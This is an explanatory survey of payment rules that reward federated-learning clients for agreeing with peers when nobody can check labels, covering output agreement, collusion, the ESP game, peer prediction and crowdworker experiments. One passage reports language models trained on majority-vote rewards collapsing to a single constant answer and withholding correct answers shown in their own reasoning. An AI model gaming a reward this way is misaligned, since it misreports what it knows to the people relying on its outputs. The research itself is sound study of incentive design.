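# Peer-consistency rewards in decentralised federated learning when no party can verify labels

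## Federated learning without a central server or a labelled test set

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing the data over. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or factories. Each client trains on its own records and shares only the resulting model parameters or predicted labels. This work takes computing time and sometimes requires collecting data, so a client with no use for the finished model will want payment. One way to set that payment is a peer-consistency reward, which depends on how a client's reports relate to those of other clients. Such rewards matter mainly where nobody can compare the reports with correct answers, as is normal when the clients share no trusted organiser and no labelled test set.

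### One round of training

The method dates from 2016, when McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it at Google with phones in mind. The photos and typed messages on a phone are good training material, and they are also private. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. A server holds the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters, w). It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them w. Each of these clients then runs stochastic gradient descent on its local data, a procedure that repeatedly nudges the parameters in whatever direction reduces the model's error, and sends back its own version, wₖ. The server takes a weighted average:

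new w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here nₖ is the number of examples client k trained on, and n is the total over the clients in the round. The next round starts from the new w.

Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The server never sees the examples and has to rely on the count nₖ that each client reports. If the third client reports 2,100 instead of 100, its weight rises to 0.7. McMahan and colleagues did not try to solve this problem; they wrote that "some trust of the server" remained necessary, and they left corrupted updates aside. They did design their method to handle non-IID data, meaning private data whose distribution differs from client to client. One person's photos are not a representative sample of everyone's, so two clients who both do their work properly may still end up with different models.

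In federated distillation, clients exchange predictions instead of model parameters. To do this they need a public unlabelled set, a shared collection of inputs that every client can label with its model and whose true labels nobody holds. *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes how a round works. Suppose the public set is 10,000 animal photos. Each client trains on its private labelled data, then runs its model on every public photo. This gives each photo a soft label, which is a set of probabilities such as 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% fox. The clients send their soft labels to a server, which combines them into one soft label per photo. The clients then download the combined labels and train on the public photos as though those labels were correct. *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (2020) uses the same cycle but starts at the download. *FedCC* (2026) adds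 a step in which clients refine their predictions before sharing them.

Federated distillation is attractive mainly because its messages are small. In *Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain*, Witt, Zafar and colleagues (2021) point out that traffic grows with the number of public items times the number of classes, whatever the size of the model. With ten classes and 10,000 photos, a client sends 100,000 numbers, whereas a popular image model has more than 23 million parameters. In their design, each client sends only one class per photo, and the system combines these by majority vote. Clients can run models of different architectures, since only the format of the outputs has to match. The design also helps with payment, because every client labels the same photos and the labels are easy to compare.

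Kovalchuk and colleagues observe that when clients' predictions are combined into a label by plain averaging, a client that guesses counts as much as one that knows. They consider honest clients whose private data contain no examples of some class, and propose giving a client less weight on photos unlike its own data. The server sets these weights using a statistical description of the private data that each client fits and uploads itself. This is a sensible way to handle honest clients that lack examples, but it is weaker against dishonest ones, because a client that would invent labels could invent the description too.

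### What the server does, and what can replace it

In a system that pays its clients, the server combines their reports, decides what each client's contribution was worth, and pays them. Witt, Heyer and colleagues (2022) note in *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* that a malicious server could shut clients out at will or refuse to pay them, and that the whole system stops if the server fails. The difficulty grows when the clients are rivals. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, give the example of MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together. Competitors have good reason not to let one of them decide what the others are paid.

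A blockchain can replace the central server. It is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and extend by an agreed procedure, which makes it very hard for any one of them to rewrite the record. A smart contract is a program on this ledger that runs automatically when a set condition is met. Witt and colleagues group the possible uses of a blockchain into four: aggregating the clients' updates, coordinating the process (for instance by registering members, running votes or choosing who will combine the models), storing the record, and making payments in cryptocurrency. With federated distillation, the contract can also count the majority vote on each photo. Because everyone can read the ledger, such systems usually prevent copying with a commit-and-reveal scheme, in which clients lock in their labels before anyone discloses them.

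Every computer in the blockchain network has to repeat every computation and store every item, so the ledger is unsuited to heavy calculation. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a reward rule for this setting should require little computation, produce the rewards in a single operation and use only whole numbers. The 2022 review selected 40 of 422 publications for close study and judged none of the systems ready for production.

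A smart contract executes a payment rule exactly as written, which prevents a server from withholding payment. But the rule can use only what is on the ledger, and the correct labels are not there. More computing power would not remove this deeper limitation.

### Why nobody can check the work

Privacy is the first obstacle to checking clients' contributions. Updated parameters do not show how many examples a client trained on or whether the labels were good. Many systems hide even the parameters through secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server compute the sum of all updates without seeing any single one. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) describes how poorly this fits with scoring clients individually. In distillation, the reports are visible, but the public set has no labels to check them against.

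Parties that want different things from a model may struggle to agree on a labelled test set. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, give the example of two private hospitals that pool their data to predict diabetes. One hospital mainly wants accurate predictions for women and the other for young patients, so whoever picks the patients in the test set decides whose data will look valuable. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same problem between competing healthcare firms. Sim and colleagues accept that accuracy on a common test set is the better measure if the parties can agree on one, but they think agreement is unlikely.

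If they do agree on a test set, they must then decide whether the clients may see it. A client that sees it can raise its score by discarding data that does not resemble the test examples. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue that the scoring must rest on something hidden from all the data owners. But a public ledger cannot keep a test set hidden, so someone must hold it, and nobody can audit the payments that this keeper announces while the set stays hidden. The test set therefore brings back the trusted central party that the blockchain was meant to remove. *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) also objects that no one knows which dataset matches the data the model will receive in future, a problem even for an honest keeper.

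The established ways of measuring contributions also have this problem. The simplest systems pay clients according to the amount of data, the accuracy or the costs they report. *FedRandom* (2026) classes weighting by reported dataset size as one of these self-reported methods. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) conclude that a self-interested client will report the best possible figures and skip the training. Tamper-resistant hardware might verify the figures, but phones and small sensors often cannot support it.

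Leave-one-out scores a client by how much the group would lose without it. If v(S) is the usefulness of a model trained by the group of clients S, for example its gain in test accuracy over an untrained model, then client k's score is v(everyone) − v(everyone except k). Suppose two clients hold identical data, and training on either's data or both raises accuracy by 30 points. Removing one client changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though there would be no model without the pair. Secure aggregation adds a further problem, because only client k can subtract its own update from the total. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues find that leave-one-out therefore becomes a score that each client computes and reports for itself.

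The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, repairs the fault with duplicates. Imagine the K clients joining the group one at a time, record how much v rises when client k joins, and average over every possible order of joining:

Shapley value of k = (1/K!) · Σ over all orders [v(those before k, and k) − v(those before k)]

In the example, each client gains 30 points in the half of the orders where it comes first and 0 in the half where it comes second, so it receives the average, 15. The two scores add up to the 30 points the pair produced. A client that never improves any group gets nothing. These properties are attractive, and researchers use the Shapley value as a benchmark even for reward rules that avoid it, as Witt and colleagues do for theirs.

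The Shapley value does not work as a payment rule here, however, because every term in its sum contains v, which normally means performance on a test set. Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation, requiring a model for every possible group of clients, or about a thousand models for ten clients and over a billion for thirty. Approximations reduce the computation by recombining updates from a single training run, but they still need data to evaluate the recombined models.

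The scores are also less reliable than the formula suggests. Pejo and colleagues found that, with every client honest, they change substantially when the server switches to another aggregation method. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* that a client could raise its Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-one-out score by four orders of magnitude by misreporting its data during the retraining that the scoring requires.

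In 2020, Sim and colleagues defined v without a test set, valuing data by how much they reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. But this work assumed that parties are honest. A party can inflate the measure by submitting the same data twice, as Sim and colleagues pointed out in 2026.

### Paying without an answer key

The only remaining option is to compare the clients' reports with one another. Peer prediction is the theory of how to do this, and Witt and colleagues apply its terms to federated learning. One photo from the public set is enough to explain these terms.

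The **task** is to say whether the photo shows a cat or a dog. No client observes the true answer, Y. A client can make an **effort** by training its model properly, at a cost. It then runs the model on the photo and privately obtains a label, Z, called its **signal**. It submits a **report**, R, which may differ from Z.

Training effort makes a client's signal informative about the true label. A trained model might return "cat" for 90% of cat photos and 10% of dog photos. An untrained one might return "cat" half of the time for either animal, so its signal carries no information about which animal is in the photo. A client reports honestly when its report R equals its signal Z, even if the model is wrong, because the client has not seen the true label.

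A strategy is a rule for turning signals into reports, given by the probabilities F(r | a) of reporting r after receiving signal a. An **uninformed strategy** is one in which the report does not depend on the signal, so F(r | a) = F(r | b) for every report r and every pair of signals a and b. Always answering "cat" is uninformed, and so is tossing a coin. A free-rider, who collects the reward without doing the training, has no signal to use and so can only follow an uninformed strategy. An informed strategy need not be honest. A client that trains carefully and then swaps "cat" and "dog" in every report is still making full use of its signal. The same terms apply when clients send parameters. Each parameter is then a task, and the signal is whether local training moves it up or down.

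Clients in this theory care about their expected payment minus the cost of effort. The designer looks for a payment rule under which training and honest reporting form a **Bayesian Nash equilibrium**, meaning that no client can expect to gain by changing its own strategy alone, given what it privately knows and what it believes about the others' signals. Suppose the other clients train and report honestly, and a client earns 10 on average by doing the same but at most 6 on average without training. Training is then worthwhile if it costs 3 but not if it costs 5, because the cost must be less than the difference in pay of 4. Since the definition takes the other clients' strategies as given, the same rule can have both a good equilibrium in which everyone trains and a bad one in which nobody does.

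### Three separate aims

A payment rule may need to get clients to train, get them to report honestly, and pay them in proportion to their contributions. It can achieve one of these without the others. A client that skips training and submits its untrained model's actual output is honest but has made no effort. Lv and colleagues describe the reverse case, a client that trains properly but then adds so much noise to its parameters to protect its privacy that the shared model suffers. A client might also train and then misreport to spoil the model for a competitor.

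Proportional pay is a separate requirement because it concerns clients who have all behaved well. A hospital with 50,000 varied scans and a clinic with 500 may both train properly and report truthfully, but the hospital will still expect more money. Peer prediction does not guarantee this. According to Sim and colleagues, with only two data sources it may pay the same for a small, uninformative dataset as for a more informative one. If the score measures what two clients' reports have in common, both clients get the same score. Sim and colleagues prove that their own mechanism secures both honest submission and fair shares for Bayesian models (models that keep a probability distribution over their parameters). It computes Shapley-type values on a validation set that a trusted mediator keeps hidden from the data owners.

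## Why paying for agreement favours a shared answer given without work

The simplest way to pay clients without an answer key is output agreement. Two clients label the same item, and each receives a fixed payment if the labels match. With the payment set at 1, client i, whose peer is client j, earns

1 if rᵢ = rⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

A smart contract can apply the rule with a single comparison, without any estimate of how accurate the clients are or how common each label is. But two clients who give the same label to every photo, without looking at any, also collect the full payment.

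### An honest equilibrium and a better-paid one

Suppose half the photos in the public set are of type A and half of type B. A client that trains properly, at a cost of c per photo, gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, and clients' errors are independent of one another. Two clients who train and report honestly match if both are right, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Because there are only two labels, they also match if both are wrong, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore match with probability 0.68, and each earns 0.68 − c per photo on average.

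If one client works honestly, the other can skip training, always answer A, and still match half the time, earning 0.5 on average. Tossing a coin earns the same. Training raises the chance of a match by 0.18, to 0.68. A client that has trained also has no reason to lie, because whichever label it sees, its peer has seen the same one with probability 0.68. Honest work is therefore an equilibrium when c, the cost of effort, is below 0.18.

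But if the peer always answers A, the best reply is to always answer A too. The table gives the average earnings of the client whose strategy is on the left.

| | Peer trains and reports honestly | Peer always answers A |
|---|---|---|
| Client trains and reports honestly | 0.68 − c | 0.5 − c |
| Client always answers A | 0.5 | 1 |

All clients giving the same constant answer is an equilibrium however much effort honest work takes, and each client earns at least 0.32 more from it than from honest work.

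Paying more does not help, because although a payment of M per match makes honest work an equilibrium for any cost below 0.18M, the advantage of the constant answer grows to 0.32M + c. Another option, which Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues studied in *Dwelling on the Negative* (2013), is to fine clients for disagreeing. With a fine of 1 per mismatch, a lone guesser facing an honest peer expects to earn nothing, while honest work earns 0.36 − c. The fine helps against a client that guesses alone, but two clients who always answer A never pay it.

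Equilibrium is a weak safeguard here because it only rules out gains for a client that changes strategy alone. Two clients who can talk to each other gain by switching together, and the rest do not have to switch at the same time. Suppose a fraction q of the peers always answer A and the rest work honestly. A client that always answers A then earns 0.5 + 0.5q, and an honest one earns 0.68 − 0.18q − c. With c = 0.1, answering A becomes the better choice once q passes about 12%, and each client that joins makes it more attractive to the next. Once all clients answer A, honest work becomes the better choice again only if about 88% of them switch back.

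### When one label is much more common

The honest equilibrium also depends on the two labels being about equally common. Let 90% of the items be of type A, as they might be if the items were medical scans and A meant "healthy". Accuracy stays at 80%. A client sees B in two situations: the item is A and the client is wrong (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or the item is B and the client is right (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). After seeing B, it should therefore believe that the item is A with probability 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The probability that an honest peer reports A is then

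0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 ≈ 0.62.

The client does better by reporting A than by reporting its own signal. Since it would also report A after seeing A, it doesn't need the signal and has no reason to train. Against an honest peer, always answering A earns 0.74, while honest reporting earns 0.68 even if training is free. Honest reporting is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even without collusion.

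Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) state the general condition for honest reporting under output agreement in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*: whichever signal a participant sees, a peer must be most likely to have seen the same one. In the example, this holds only while a client's accuracy exceeds the share of the more common label. The incentive to train shrinks well before the two are equal. The highest cost of effort that the rule can support falls from 0.18 when the labels are balanced to 0.06 when 70% of the items are A, and to zero at 80%.

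Clients who all answer A every time make the combined answer less accurate, even though each is right on 90% of the items and a trained client on only 80%. A majority vote among eleven honest trained clients would be right about 99% of the time, because their errors are independent. A vote among eleven clients who always answer A would still be right only 90% of the time, because they are all wrong on every B.

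### Collusion, convergence and guessing

Clients can reach a shared answer without work in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another. In explicit collusion, they communicate and agree on the answer beforehand. In tacit convergence, each client adjusts its reports to whatever has been paying, without communicating with the others. In individual guessing, which does not require repeated play, a client works out which answer its peers are likely to give and submits that, as in the example with the scans.

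Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, simulated tacit convergence. Replicator dynamics is a model of learning, borrowed from evolutionary biology, in which strategies that earn more than average spread. If xₖ is the share of the population using strategy k, it changes at the rate

xₖ · (earnings of k − average earnings).

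Each member of the simulated population either reported honestly, always answered 0, or always answered 1. The two types of item were equally common, and signals were right 80% of the time on one type and 90% on the other, slightly better than in the example above. Even when at least half the population started out honest, it could end with everyone answering 0 or everyone answering 1. Experiments with paid crowdworkers have given conflicting results on whether people behave this way.

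Frongillo and colleagues argue that the usual analysis makes output agreement look better than it is, because it assumes that a signal is as coarse as a report. A client's model returns something finer, such as a 55% probability of "cat", which the client must turn into a single label. In their example, people grade essays as "high" or "low". Each grader's impression is the sum of the essay's quality and personal noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the organiser asks for "high" whenever the impression exceeds 0.1.

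If the cut-off is 0.1, a grader with an impression of 0.11 ought to answer "high". But an impression slightly above average is probably due in part to noise, so the grader should expect a peer's to be closer to the average of zero. The chance that the peer's is above 0.1 is only 0.48, so "low" pays better. Once the graders nearest the cut-off have switched, it has in effect risen to perhaps 0.13, and the graders just above that face the same choice. The cut-off keeps rising until everyone always answers "low". If it starts below zero, it falls until everyone always answers "high". Only a cut-off of exactly zero is an equilibrium, and any small error starts the drift. This is a stronger objection to output agreement than the running example, because the labels here are nearly balanced and every grader starts by looking at what they grade.

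Language models trained by majority vote can drift in a similar way. The model answers each question many times, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that, after 846 steps of such training on science questions, gave 0 as its final answer to both a problem about a sugar solution and a problem about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward each time. The correct answers appeared in its written reasoning, so the model had obtained the signal but did not report it.

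According to *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), rewarding agreement pushes a model towards the answer it already finds most likely, right or wrong. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented this collapse. But with one version of the bonus, an amount that protected a fresh model did not rescue one that had already collapsed, much as a population that has settled on A is hard to bring back.

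These experiments are only a partial guide to federated learning. All the answers come from a single model whose parameters change together, so they converge more easily than answers from separately owned clients would. The collapse is also not inevitable, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) aims to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace verified answers.

### The ESP game

People have also played output agreement on a large scale. In their 2021 blockchain design, Witt and colleagues liken labelling a public dataset to crowdsourcing, in which strangers on the internet label items for a reward. The ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish presented in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), was an early and very successful case. A server paired players at random and showed both the same image. Each player typed words without seeing the other's guesses until both had typed the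 same word. A pair had two and a half minutes to agree on up to 15 images and scored points for each match. The matched word became a label for the image and a "taboo word" that later pairs could not use for it.

In four months, 13,630 players produced about 1.27 million labels for about 294,000 images. The labels were good. Fifteen people who had not played examined the first six labels of each of 20 images, and said on average that they would use 85% of the words to describe the image and that 1.7% had nothing to do with it. Although the rules never asked players to describe the image, it was all that two strangers who could not communicate had in common, so typing something related to it was the easiest way to match. The players were also there for fun, and cheating would have won them only points.

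Von Ahn and Dabbish foresaw that a large group might collude explicitly, perhaps by agreeing through a popular website to type "a" for every image. Random pairing makes it unlikely that two members of a small group will meet. Against a large group, they planned to watch for a sudden fall in the time players took to match and, if they saw one, to pair people with recordings of earlier games. They also suggested making each matched word taboo for the rest of a pair's session, so that "a" would work only once.

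Most of these defences are hard to apply to federated learning. Recorded games serve as a stock of trusted reports, which someone has to hold. Banning a label after its first use is unworkable in a classification task with only two labels. Random pairing is still possible, but it doesn't stop clients from using a strategy they have all read about, or from each arriving at the popular answer independently.

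Individual guessing worked well in the ESP game. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) describes a program that played without access to the images, using only the displayed taboo words and statistics on which words tend to follow which. Given "car" and "suv", for instance, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". Over 205 games with human partners, it found a match on 69% of all images and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. But it relied heavily on earlier players' work. The published counts imply that it matched on only about a tenth of the images without taboo words. A free-rider in a federation would have a similar advantage if it could read labels that others had already submitted.

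The human players made the program's task easier by favouring general words, because a player who recognises an oak is more likely to match on "tree" or "green" than on "oak". Colours made up over 10% of the taboo words, and 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man".

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, showed why rewarding agreement can favour low effort. In their model, each player chooses an effort level and then the order in which to type words for an image. Low effort means drawing a fixed number of words from the most frequent ones that fit the image, and high effort means drawing the same number from all the words that fit. Players want to match as early as possible and do not care on which word. Jain and Parkes proved that it is an equilibrium for both players to choose low effort and type their words from most to least frequent.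 The result holds unless all words are equally frequent, and it does not assume that players prefer to avoid effort.

High effort fares worse here than honest work does in the two-label example, because low effort is the best reply even to a peer that makes a high effort. Common words are still the ones such a peer is most likely to have drawn. The damage is milder, though, because low-effort players still look at the image and can give true labels, such as "building" for a Victorian house. As a remedy, Jain and Parkes considered a scoring system that makes players prefer matches on rarer words. High effort can then be an equilibrium if word frequencies fall off roughly as they do in English and the point differences between words suit the model.

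### Agreement elicits common knowledge

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, concluded that output agreement can reliably bring out common knowledge even if players hold back what a peer might not know. Common knowledge is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. The paper allows for partial agreement, with a reward that falls as the distance between two answers grows. Waggoner and Chen proved that for any question and any pair of players, there is an equilibrium in which both give the answer that follows from their common knowledge, and in which either would expect a lower reward for answering differently. In this equilibrium, a player who recognises a woodcock types "bird" when paired with someone who may know only that it is a bird.

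In the two-label example, whichever label a client sees, its peer may have seen either one, so nothing about an individual photo is common knowledge. The theorem therefore guarantees only the equilibrium in which clients report the same label for every photo. The honest equilibrium exists only because of the particular numbers assumed in the example.

Waggoner and Chen also showed that careful reasoning can lead two players to the wrong answer even when they don't communicate. Suppose there are three possible situations. The true answer is A in the first, which has probability 0.40, and B in the second and third, which have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. Client 1 can tell the first situation from the other two, so it always knows the answer. Client 2 can tell only the third from the other two. If client 2 is honest, it reports A in the first two situations, where A is slightly more likely,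 and B in the third.

When client 1 knows that the answer is B, the second situation is more likely than the third, and client 2 reports A in the second situation. So client 1 reports A here too, which means that it always reports A. Client 2's best reply is also to always report A. Both clients therefore report A even though the true answer is B 60% of the time, and even in the third situation, where both know for certain that it is B.

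Other payment rules face the same limits. Waggoner and Chen proved that no rule that works without verification can guarantee a strict equilibrium more informative than common knowledge unless it assumes something about what the players know. They also showed that almost every rule that works without verification has equilibria in which the reports carry no information. A better rule can make those equilibria pay less than honest work but cannot eliminate them.

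## First repairs that score reports against known beliefs, 2004 to 2014

The first repairs to output agreement made assumptions about what the clients know. Waggoner and Chen later showed that such assumptions are needed to elicit more than common knowledge. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the method that gave peer prediction its name. The method was meant for product reviews, and it assumes that the organiser already knows how common each kind of product is and how reliably reviewers recognise it.

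### Turning a report into a forecast

Rewarding agreement encourages people to hide an uncommon signal, so Miller and colleagues have the organiser turn each report into a forecast of a peer's report. In the photo example, the organiser assumes that the client really saw the label it submitted and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a peer is to report each label. The organiser then pays the client according to how well this forecast fits the peer's actual report.

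Such payments need a **proper scoring rule**. A scoring rule S(q, x) gives the payment for announcing the probabilities q when the outcome turns out to be x. A forecaster who really believes p expects to earn

Σ p(x) · S(q, x).

The rule is proper if, whatever p is, no announcement has a higher expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a lower one. A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome is not proper. Someone who thinks A has a 68% chance would expect a score of 0.56 from announcing 68% and 0.68 from announcing 100%. The logarithmic rule, S(q, x) = ln q(x), is strictly proper, because announcing q instead of p lowers the expected score by Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x)), which is positive unless q and p are the same.

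In the photo example with balanced labels, a client that sees A expects an honest peer to report A with probability 0.68, so a report of A becomes a forecast of 68% A and 32% B. An honest client facing an honest peer earns on average

0.68 · ln 0.68 + 0.32 · ln 0.32 ≈ −0.63,

while one that swaps its label earns −0.90. (The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive without changing anyone's incentives.) Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. But so is always answering A, and it pays more. The peer then always gives the label with the 68% forecast, so each client earns ln 0.68 ≈ −0.39 on every photo and needs no training.

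In this balanced example, the method is the same as output agreement with a smaller reward, apart from a constant. Adding 1.14 to every payment makes a match pay 0.75 and a mismatch pay 0.

The benefit appears when one label is much more common, as with the medical scans, 90% of which are healthy (type A). Here a report of A becomes a forecast that a peer will report A with 78% probability, and a report of B becomes a forecast of A with 62% probability. A client that sees B expects a score of −0.67 from reporting B and −0.74 from reporting A, so it does better by being honest, whereas under output agreement it did better by reporting A. A is still the peer's more likely report in the forecast for B, so the client can report B without expecting the peer to do the same.

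Miller and colleagues also proved that multiplying all payments by a large enough factor covers any fixed cost of effort. In the scan example, a client with an honest peer earns only 0.019 more per scan by training than by always answering A, so if training costs 0.1 per scan, the factor has to be more than five. No factor would have worked under output agreement. But the factor also multiplies the advantage of both clients always answering A, which earns them −0.24 per scan, compared with −0.56 if both are honest.

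The organiser must know the share of each label and the clients' accuracy, and the clients must accept its figures. An organiser that wrongly assumed the scans were evenly split would use the 68% forecasts. Its rule would again amount to output agreement, and a client that saw B would report A. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings and letting participants declare beliefs that differ from the organiser's. A new federation with an unlabelled public set has no past ratings.

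They also examined signals finer than the available reports, where Frongillo and colleagues later found that output agreement drifts. If there are only two kinds of product and higher signals are always stronger evidence of the good kind, the organiser can make choosing the right grade an equilibrium by placing the cut-offs between grades and setting payments with another proper rule (the quadratic one, 2q(x) − Σ q(y)²). It remained an open question whether this is possible with more kinds of product.

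Miller and colleagues acknowledged that raters could collude. They suggested subtracting another rater's score from each rater's pay, so that the payments sum to zero and the group cannot raise its total. In the photo example, however, honest clients and clients who always answer A would then both average zero before costs, and the latter would save the cost of training. They also suggested picking each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, and hiring an outside expert, who would be another trusted party, when the ratings look suspicious.

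### Asking for a forecast as well as an answer

Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, works without an organiser who knows the probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Part of the pay is an information score, which for answer k is

ln(actual share of k / geometric mean of the predicted shares of k).

An answer scores well when it is more common than people predicted, even if it is not the most common. The rest of the pay rewards accurate predictions. If a respondent predicts the share yₖ for answer k and the actual share is xₖ, this part is Σ xₖ · ln(yₖ / xₖ), which reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction is exact.

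In one example, a large crowd of honest clients looks at the same medical scan. If the scan is type B, 80% of them report B, but on average they predict that only 34.3% will, so B scores ln(0.80 / 0.343) ≈ 0.85. If the scan is type A, 20% report B against an average prediction of 24.3%, so B scores −0.19. A client that has seen B thinks the scan is more than twice as likely to be type A as type B, but it still expects to score 0.13 by reporting B and −0.31 by reporting A. This is because clients that have seen B expect it to be more common than other clients do, so they think the crowd underestimates it.

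The constant answer also loses its advantage on the information score. If all clients answer A and predict that everyone will, they score ln(1 / 1) = 0, while honest clients average 0.06 on the scans. Prelec's scheme is zero-sum when the information and prediction scores have equal weight, so a group that always answers A again earns as much as an honest group, with less effort. If the prediction score has less weight, honest clients earn more before costs, and scaling up the rewards can then cover the cost of training.

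The guarantee requires two assumptions. Respondents must start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, although the organiser does not have to know those beliefs. The crowd must also be large enough that one answer hardly changes the proportion of respondents giving each answer, and how large depends on the shared beliefs. A federation of ten hospitals may be too small. Its clients would also have to predict the other models' labels on every photo, which training a classifier does not prepare it to do.

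### Paying for all but one

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, again assumed that the organiser knows the probabilities, and looked for payments that would leave a coalition with nothing to gain. They first explained why comparing each report with only one other cannot achieve this. In their example, customers rate a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers, bad ones satisfy 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. Suppose a customer is paid $1.54 when both reports are good and $2.62 when both are bad. If other customers are honest, an honest report then earns $1 more on average than a lie, whatever the customer saw. But customers average about $1.41 if they are all honest, and $2.62 if they all complain every time. With two possible reports and one peer, there is always at least one constant answer that earns more than honesty when everyone gives it.

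Jurca and Faltings therefore let the payment depend on how many of the other participants report each label. They used linear programming to find the cheapest payments that satisfy a list of linear conditions. If the only condition is that honesty must earn more than lying by a set margin, the cheapest scheme pays for unanimity, which rewards a coalition whose members all give the same report. They then added the condition that when everyone else gives the same answer, a participant must earn slightly more by disagreeing than by agreeing. The resulting scheme pays mainly when all but one of the others agree with the report. It needs at least four participants, because with three, no count of the other two reports can favour one label without also rewarding unanimity.

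In the photo example, suppose four clients label each photo, and each earns P when exactly two of the other three match its label. With honest peers, an honest client earns P with probability 0.33, and one that always answers A earns it with probability 0.24. Training is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.086P. When all four always answer A, nobody earns anything, so a small payment to any client whose label differs from the other three gives each of them a reason to answer differently.

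But suppose three clients always answer A and the fourth always answers B. Each of the three has exactly two peers who agree with it, so each earns P on every photo, about three times the honest average. The fourth earns only the token payment, but it would earn nothing if it switched to A, so this arrangement is an equilibrium. Swapping the two labels throughout is another, and no payments can rule it out here because the labels are interchangeable in this example.

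Jurca and Faltings classified coalitions by whether they include everyone, whether members can use different strategies, and whether members can pay one another. A coalition with all three features cannot be stopped, because it will choose the reports that earn the most money and share the proceeds. In 2009 Jurca and Faltings thought side-payments unlikely on review sites, where rewards were often points that users could not transfer. Cryptocurrency can be transferred, and a single party that runs several clients does not need to transfer anything.

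Jurca and Faltings assumed that when a coalition includes only some participants, those outside it report honestly. Stronger protection costs more. With four customers, their plumber scheme costs about 1.82 per honest report to make honesty the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, and about 1.30 if dishonest equilibria may remain as long as none pays everyone more than honesty does.

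### Do people find the uninformative equilibria?

Miller and colleagues had expected participants to settle on honest reporting, because they would have little chance to communicate and many would prefer to tell the truth. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* in 2014, with nearly 2,000 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each game's Halloween story, the players visit one of two houses, chosen at random, and each secretly receives a sweet. One house gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give gummy bears. Each player then tells a clown which sweet they received, and the clown pays according to the players' claims.

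Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules of the kind that Jurca and Faltings had studied, with about 100 games for each. In each game, three or four strangers played 20 or 30 rounds together. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Every player had read a tutorial and passed a quiz on the rules. Each was paid a $1 fee plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which was between $0.10 and $1.50.

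| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same sweet | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, unequal prizes | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | about 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| One peer, equal prizes | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Three peers, an extra reward for breaking unanimity | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% on a three-to-one split | none |
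| Three peers, very low pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming M&M's, but the share rose as players learned which reports paid. Equal prizes were meant to make coordination harder, but players noticed that gummy bears were slightly more common (55% of sweets) and converged on those. The two rules with three peers prevented most groups from settling on a shared answer but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, over half of the players followed a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they could not work out the payment table.

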